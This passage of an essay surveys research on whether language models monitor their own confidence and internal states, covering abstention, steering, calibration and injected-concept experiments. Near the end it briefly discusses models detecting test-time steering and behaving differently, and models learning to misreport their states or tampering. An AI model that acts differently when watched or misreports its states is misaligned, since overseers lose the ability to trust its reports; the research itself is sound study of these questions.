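In Phase 3 the researchers steered Gemma's activations. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting pattern did not just separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then added or subtracted it while Gemma worked on 500 other questions:

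| Steering | Questions on which Gemma abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The questions were the same in every condition, so their wording can't explain the change in abstention rate. Steering is the counterpart of disrupting a monkey's prefrontal cortex, and it lets the experimenter raise or lower the model's confidence.

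But the pattern may have directly pushed Gemma towards or away from abstaining, as if someone had stimulated the part of a monkey's brain that moves its hand to the opt-out key. The researchers derived the pattern from trials on which option 5 was available, and chose those trials partly by the probability of option 5. They did this because a steering pattern should normally come from the setting in which it will be used. Using a pattern from Phase 1, where the model could not abstain, would have made the test cleaner.

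Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining (option 5) to the four real options, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The first figure is less informative than it seems, because Gemma always gives the option with the highest probability and so can abstain less only if probability moves from option 5 to the others, whatever the cause.

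In Phase 4, the researchers clarified the meaning of option 5. They told the model to choose it, as a request for expert advice, whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. In GPT-4o, the Phase 1 confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size (1.09 and 1.03), and no other predictor exceeded 0.22. GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was about 46%.

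Raising the threshold is like rewarding an animal more for declining. GPT-4o responded much as Proust reports that people do, and the other three models also used both confidence and the threshold. Gemma did so only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instructions and picked the one that made it abstain most at the highest threshold.

The researchers also showed each model its own Phase 1 answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped to predict abstention beyond what the probabilities alone predicted. Kumaran and colleagues see this as consistent with a second-order evaluation, though not proof of one. The ratings would also improve the prediction if they and the probabilities were two noisy measures of a single first-order estimate.

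### Scoring a model's confidence

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied signal detection theory to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. The models did three tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. This resembles the betting tests, except that the ratings had no consequences. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected most of the evidence behind the answers.

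The ratio does not correct for differences in difficulty between sentences, so a model could do well by giving low ratings to sentences that anyone would find ambiguous. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models truly monitor themselves.

Most questions that people ask language models do not have two fixed answers, which rules out meta-d′, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* An open question such as "Who painted this?" gives no d′ to compare with meta-d′. If a researcher instead treats "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and the level of confidence as the response, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table, and their ratio will be close to 1 however well the model monitors itself.

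Cacioli instead measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The score is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it removes all the uncertainty. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Four small models (two versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2) each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, for 224,000 trials in all. On the main question set, at one of these settings, scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3.

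These differences affect how much accuracy a model would gain by withholding its less confident answers. If the Llama model kept only the half of its answers with the highest confidence, its accuracy would rise from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma's would start higher and rise less, from 62.7% to 80.1%.

Cacioli's measure does not require a model to represent its own state. Cacioli describes the average log-probability as a measure of fluency, which is similar to the cue used by the people who trusted large print. The results also depend heavily on scoring the primary task correctly. Cacioli withdrew an earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence, after discovering that the automatic marker had marked many correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. This mistake is less likely when a monkey answers by touching one of four pictures.

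Another weakness of stated ratings is that they can cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and found that three values made up at least 78% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. Dai and Wang also report ratios of meta-d′ to d′, but they calculate d′ from confidence and correctness, a method Cacioli warns against.

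### Keep or withdraw

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) contains the test closest to an animal's bet. Twenty models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 524 questions each. After most of the questions, they chose whether to keep or withdraw their answer and whether to bet on it. No model named in the studies here is from after April 2026. Later models may do better, since Ackerman found improvement from older models to newer ones.

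Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 39.4 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.4 by 27.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Cacioli says this pattern is consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring at all, as is the betting of the macaque Murph, who bet high on nearly every trial. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers, though nearly all the answers Cacioli could score were right.

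As in the betting tests, response competition cannot explain a selective withdrawal. However, the comparison pools easy and hard questions, so visible difficulty can explain it. The invented jay that responds only to the delay would also pass this test.

In another part of the battery, a model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli describes them as monitoring without regulating their behaviour. But a model with a better than even chance of being right earns more on average by answering directly, even if the hint guarantees success. Sonnet's average score was 0.91, so it had little reason to ask for hints. Similarly, the rats that could win six pellets or take three did better on average to attempt the test whenever their chance of success was above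 half.

Petrova, Burden and Wynne, in *MetaLoop*, gave the same seven tasks to 12 models and 460 people. Most of the models produced usable confidence signals but acted on them poorly, and only one was both well calibrated and sensible in its wagers. People also had trouble acting on their confidence, but they were too afraid of losses, while the models were overconfident.

### Could another model have told?

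Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, in effect applied Hampton's test for private cues, with other models as the observers. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The models answered yes or no, and the researchers checked how they did on the problems.

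A model whose confidence reflects its own abilities should tend to do better than another model on questions where it answers yes and the other answers no. The correlation between these differences in confidence and performance averaged only 0.037 on general knowledge, and it disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. A model's yes predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own.

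MATH, a benchmark of school and competition mathematics, seemed to be an exception, but models trained to reason step by step had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting exclude such cases because they want to know whether a model can judge its ability without first trying the problem. Hampton's broader definition would probably include them, since a student who tries a sum to see whether she can do it is monitoring herself.

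Moran and Whiting also gave each question one score for how confident the models were as a group and another for how well they did. They compared these scores on all the questions, and then only on contested ones, where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right:

| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
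| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The link between confidence and performance came largely from questions that were trivial or impossible for nearly every model. In the one clear exception, the researchers asked models that had solved a MATH problem whether they could have solved it with less information, and the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34.

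Some of the collapse is a statistical effect of removing the extremes. Among professional basketball players, for example, height is a poor guide to who scores most because they are all tall. The comparison between pairs of models is better evidence, but it is also limited. Two monkeys that see the same list will both tend to forget the items in the middle, so each could predict the other's errors fairly well from its own memory, without a public cue. Models trained on much the same text may likewise be unsure of the same questions, each because of its own activations. Moran and Whiting's result is therefore evidence against a model knowing what is peculiar to itself, but it does not show that models have no private cues.

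The designs exclude different cues:

| Test | Closest animal test | What it excludes or controls for | What could still guide the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate Game | Declining a trial | Length, topic and other measured signs of difficulty | Visible signs that nobody measured |
| Second Chance Game | Planning for a later need | Random guessing and, in three models, added noise | A push away from the strongest option |
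| Abstaining, free or with a threshold (Kumaran and colleagues) | Declining a trial, with changing payoffs | Average difficulty, topic and wording | Visible signs that these measures miss |
| Steering (Kumaran and colleagues) | Disrupting the brain | Every cue in the question | A direct push towards option 5 |
| Rating two-choice answers (Servajean and Servajean) | Betting on an answer | The overall difficulty of the task, but no cue in a particular sentence | How ambiguous a sentence looks |
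| Keeping or withdrawing (Cacioli) | Betting on an answer | Response competition, but no public cue | How hard the question looks |
| Comparing pairs of models (Moran and Whiting) | Hampton's observer | Any cue that both models use in the same way | Solving the problem first |

Ackerman's positive results and Moran and Whiting's negative ones may be compatible. Moran and Whiting asked models about their own abilities, and Ackerman found that answers to such questions depend more on how hard a question looks than models' choices do. A single yes-or-no answer could also miss an effect as weak as those in the Delegate Game. However, Ackerman did not control for which questions other models get wrong. Adding that control to the Delegate Game would show whether a model's choices contain any information about its own errors that another model could not supply.

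## Whether the conceptual gap matters for AI

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer staff questions and wants it to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. If the model mostly makes mistakes about rare drugs, it can abstain on questions about them, and the hospital doesn't need to know whether it used information about its own internal state to do so. The hospital would need to know more to trust the model's reports about its own states, such as whether someone had tampered with it. Determining whether the model deserves moral consideration would require knowing still more.

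Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition of metacognition in language models. Researchers often use the word when a model merely reviews and revises its own output. Yet some of the applications the survey lists, such as passing a medical question to a doctor when the evidence conflicts, seem to need only a measure that predicts errors.

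### Predicting errors

Even this modest aim requires a suitable measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash was correct about whether it knew the answer 90.7% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini got 92.7% of the trivia questions right, so it would have done better by saying yes every time. It also correctly answered 77% of the questions it said it didn't know. On z(hits) − z(false alarms), which compares how often a model says yes for questions it gets right and for questions it gets wrong, Gemini scored 0.68, while the other two scored about 0.95.

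Park and colleagues also point out that a model can become more reliable by detecting which questions look difficult, without assessing its own knowledge. A hospital could still use such a model, as long as the questions that looked difficult remained the ones it got wrong.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, provide a harder test of whether predicting errors is enough. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, they asked the models in words how likely they were to be right. These estimates barely correlated with the probability the models gave the correct option (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on question categories left out of training. Some of the gain may come from a change of method, since the researchers read the trained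 estimates from the models' activations instead of asking for them in words.

Yax and colleagues then compared these estimates with how consistently each model answered. They defined consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 1 if one option gets all the probability and 0 if every option gets the same. Four invented questions with four options each show how it can differ from accuracy:

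| The model's state | Probability of the correct option | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 97% | 0.88 |
| Torn between the right option and one other | 50% | 0.50 |
| No idea | 25% | 0 |
| Sure and wrong | 1% | 0.88 |

If confidence follows consistency, it will be as high in the last row as in the first. This is roughly what happened on unfamiliar topics. When the model Qwen3.5-9B answered medical questions on topics outside its training, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was often very confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic problems that closely resembled its training problems, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

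Suppose the hospital lets its model answer whenever confidence is above 80%. The model might get 95% of these answers right on a familiar topic and 70% on an unfamiliar one, with the same average confidence on both. Someone who took the 0.73 to mean that the models had learned to know what they know would not expect this difference, so the unclear concept could lead to a practical mistake. The hospital could avoid that mistake by finding out which cue the confidence depends on and testing the model on new topics, without having to find out whether the model represents its own states.

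Yax and colleagues use the term "first-person" metacognition for tracking consistency, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare tracking accuracy to "third-person" metacognition, in which the model learns its record on a topic, as an observer could. In research on monkeys, a private cue is better evidence of metacognition than a public one. For the hospital, the third-person method is better on familiar topics because it can catch confident mistakes, while the first-person signal is less precise but carries over to new topics.

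Yax and colleagues suggest combining the two. They doubt that a model can detect every confident error from its internal signals, because a false belief can produce the same signal as a true one, just as a person can feel sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Their models were small and answered without step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning might expose some of these errors.

### Planting a thought

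Testing whether a model can report its own states is harder, since the model may only be imitating people. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by planting a state in a model and then asking about it. To find a pattern to plant for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it responded to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

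On injection trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before or while naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

Lindsey gave the model the same text with and without an injection, so the model could not get the answer from the text. Washburn's magnetic pulses likewise changed a monkey's state without changing the picture, but Lindsey could also ask the model about the disturbance itself.

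An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this with questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. This result may not hold in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, stronger injections increased a general bias towards yes but not sensitivity to the injection.

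*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two much larger open models. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, but it reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a bias towards answering yes does not seem to explain all of its reports.

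Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, much as Hampton's monkeys might detect a memory without access to its content.

The success rate also depends on how willing a model is to report anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed an activation pattern that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

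### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the input alone must not be enough to produce the report. The second is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a second-order state, such as "my answer was a guess". They argue that a test can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting.

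They first re-examined tests they call self-report classification. In a 2025 experiment, Li Ji-An and others divided sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. In one version, the groups came from a classifier trained on the model's activations to separate descriptions of wrongdoing from other sentences. The model could therefore succeed by noticing which sentences described wrongdoing.

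Singh and colleagues randomly relabelled the sentences before training the classifier, so that the groups still depended on activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the larger group. In another version of the task, simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the model.

They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and others. Models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured a known fact over contrary evidence in the prompt. For example, the fact might be that Paris is the capital of France, and the prompt might claim that it is Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons. In one comparison, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

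These classifiers serve the same role as Hampton's observer. They show that the tasks do not require privileged access, though a model might still have used it. The fall after random relabelling also does not establish what models lack, because even a system with access to an arbitrary pattern of activation may have difficulty learning it from examples.

### The gaslight control

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition because the injection changes the activations but not the text. Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed just by detecting that something is odd, since only the trials with an injection were unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations directly.

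When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified the gaslight trials as injections. A person might do the same, because "injected thought" is closer to what happened than "no intervention". Singh and colleagues therefore added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen tended to report no intervention.

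This is a good reason to doubt that the models' reports are specifically about their activations. It is weaker evidence that the models cannot introspect. They could have identified the gaslight trials just by reading the prompt, and their failure to do so suggests they were bad at the task in general. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. They also say that even a model that passed the three-way test might have no second-order states.

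Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task to answer objections like these. They showed a model ten words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the position of the injection or answer "none", so a bias towards yes would not help. Three small models correctly identified the position on an average of 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

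When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size, the models detected at most 7% of them and reported a position no more often than when nothing had changed. This is evidence against the explanation that the models detect any large disturbance. But the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier trials and had not selected the random patterns this way, so a detector tuned to certain kinds of disturbance could produce the same results. They also had no gaslight condition, so their models might still confuse a misleading prompt with an injection.

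Their other reply is that detecting an anomaly can itself count as introspection. They require the report to depend on the internal change through an internal route, not just translate that change directly into an answer. In their models, one group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and another affected which position it named. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the models reported far fewer positions, even if the second group still encoded the position.

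However, a separate stage need not be second-order, as the lamp circuit in the egg-grading machine shows. A burglar alarm can have the same two stages, with a panel that registers which window has opened and a switch that determines whether the siren sounds. Zou and colleagues make only a functional claim, and Singh and colleagues could accept their findings while denying that the second condition is met.

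### Private to whom?

Singh's first condition resembles Hampton's private cues, but privacy is harder to define for a model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) counts a model's self-report as introspective if the report is accurate and the model's internal state helped to cause it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too lenient. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes the person and shows them the thermometer. If the person has a fever, they can now report it accurately, and the fever caused the report, but anyone could have learned of it the same way.

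Song and colleagues instead define introspection as getting information about one's internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this on a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Whatever the setting, four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a sentence they had been told to make "crazy", and a low one after a "factual" sentence. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. This test rather favours the sceptic, because the setting acts after the network has calculated its probabilities, and the model can infer it only from the words that come out.

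Hampton defines private cues relative to an observer who cannot look inside the animal's brain, so Kiani and Shadlen's recordings did not make their monkeys' cue public. Anyone can read every activation in an open model, so it could have no private cues if "private" meant hidden from everyone else. Song and colleagues instead compare how much computation the model and an outside observer need to get the same information.

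The two definitions can classify the same signal differently. The consistency of one of Yax's models is private by Hampton's standard, as are the answer probabilities it comes from. But someone with access to the model could read those probabilities in a single run, so the model may not have the advantage that Song and colleagues require.

Their definition also has an odd consequence: a model could stop counting as introspective because somebody invented a way to read its activations with less computation. That is reasonable for deciding whether to ask the model or inspect it, but strange for deciding whether the model has a mind, since nothing in the model would have changed.

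### What changes when the subject is a model

Language models have access to public cues that monkeys lack. A model may have been trained on thousands of statements that organic chemistry is difficult, along with people's accounts of having a word on the tip of their tongue. Park and colleagues tried to control for familiar cues by teaching a model fictional facts. After they trained it to judge its knowledge of real trivia, it also became better at judging its knowledge of the fictional facts. Human writing about which topics are difficult could not have helped with the fictional facts, but the model could still have used the consistency of its answers.

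Many of the other problems have close counterparts in animal research:

| Problem in animal tests | Counterpart in language models | A control that models allow |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus looks difficult | The wording or topic has a reputation for difficulty | See whether a classifier can do the task from the input alone |
| The animal notices its own hesitation | The model reads what it has already written | Score only the first token of the answer |
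| The animal dislikes opting out or always bets high | Training has made the model reluctant to report inner states or quick to say yes | Remove the pattern behind refusals, or ask questions whose answer is no |
| The trial is unusual in some other way | The prompt or the injection makes the model's state unusual | Compare injected concepts with misleading prompts and random patterns |

Researchers can also run the same trial twice, changing only one component, which they cannot do with an animal. They can also test a model at different stages of its training, and researchers studying the origins of monitoring in macaques have no comparable method. Macar and colleagues, for example, found that Gemma could not distinguish injection trials from normal ones before the training that turned it into an assistant.

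Singh and colleagues suggest that a component of a model that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and that other processes should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate the component's supposed meaning from whatever activates it. If injections usually make activations larger, researchers could test the component on large activations without an injection and on injections that leave activation size unchanged.

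Researchers can examine the components behind a model's reports in more detail than they can with a monkey, but they will still need a definition of introspection. Zou and colleagues examined these components in detail, and it is still open to dispute whether their findings count as introspection.

### When a functional measure is enough

Many safety questions are about what a model can do. For example, researchers sometimes steer a model's activations during a test and need to know whether it will detect the steering and behave differently. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model has a second-order state or just a simple detector, like a burglar alarm.

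The measure still has to match the purpose. Suppose developers rely on a model to report tampering. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 involve tampering and 5,000 contain a prompt that pushes the model towards an obsession. If the model raises the alarm in 20% of both groups and in no other conversations, only 20 of its 1,020 alarms will be for tampering. The developers would need something like the gaslight control to discover this, but not a theory of self-representation. They would also have to test the model in situations where it has an incentive to misreport, since Lindsey warns that a model able to introspect might learn to misreport its states.

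For claims about consciousness or moral status, the importance of the gap depends on the theory of consciousness. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents that state, so Singh's second condition is essential. A test that a burglar alarm could pass in principle cannot show that a model meets that condition. On theories that tie consciousness to biology, introspection may be irrelevant. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the injection experiments, but adds that people may have to decide before philosophers agree whether AI systems deserve moral consideration.

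The best argument for using functional measures even here is that people who have to decide will want some evidence and may have nothing better. But they would need to state which theory makes the evidence relevant. If a model's reports turned out to come from a simple anomaly detector, someone who held a higher-order theory would lose one reason for thinking the model conscious, while someone who thought that only living things could be conscious would have no reason to change their mind.
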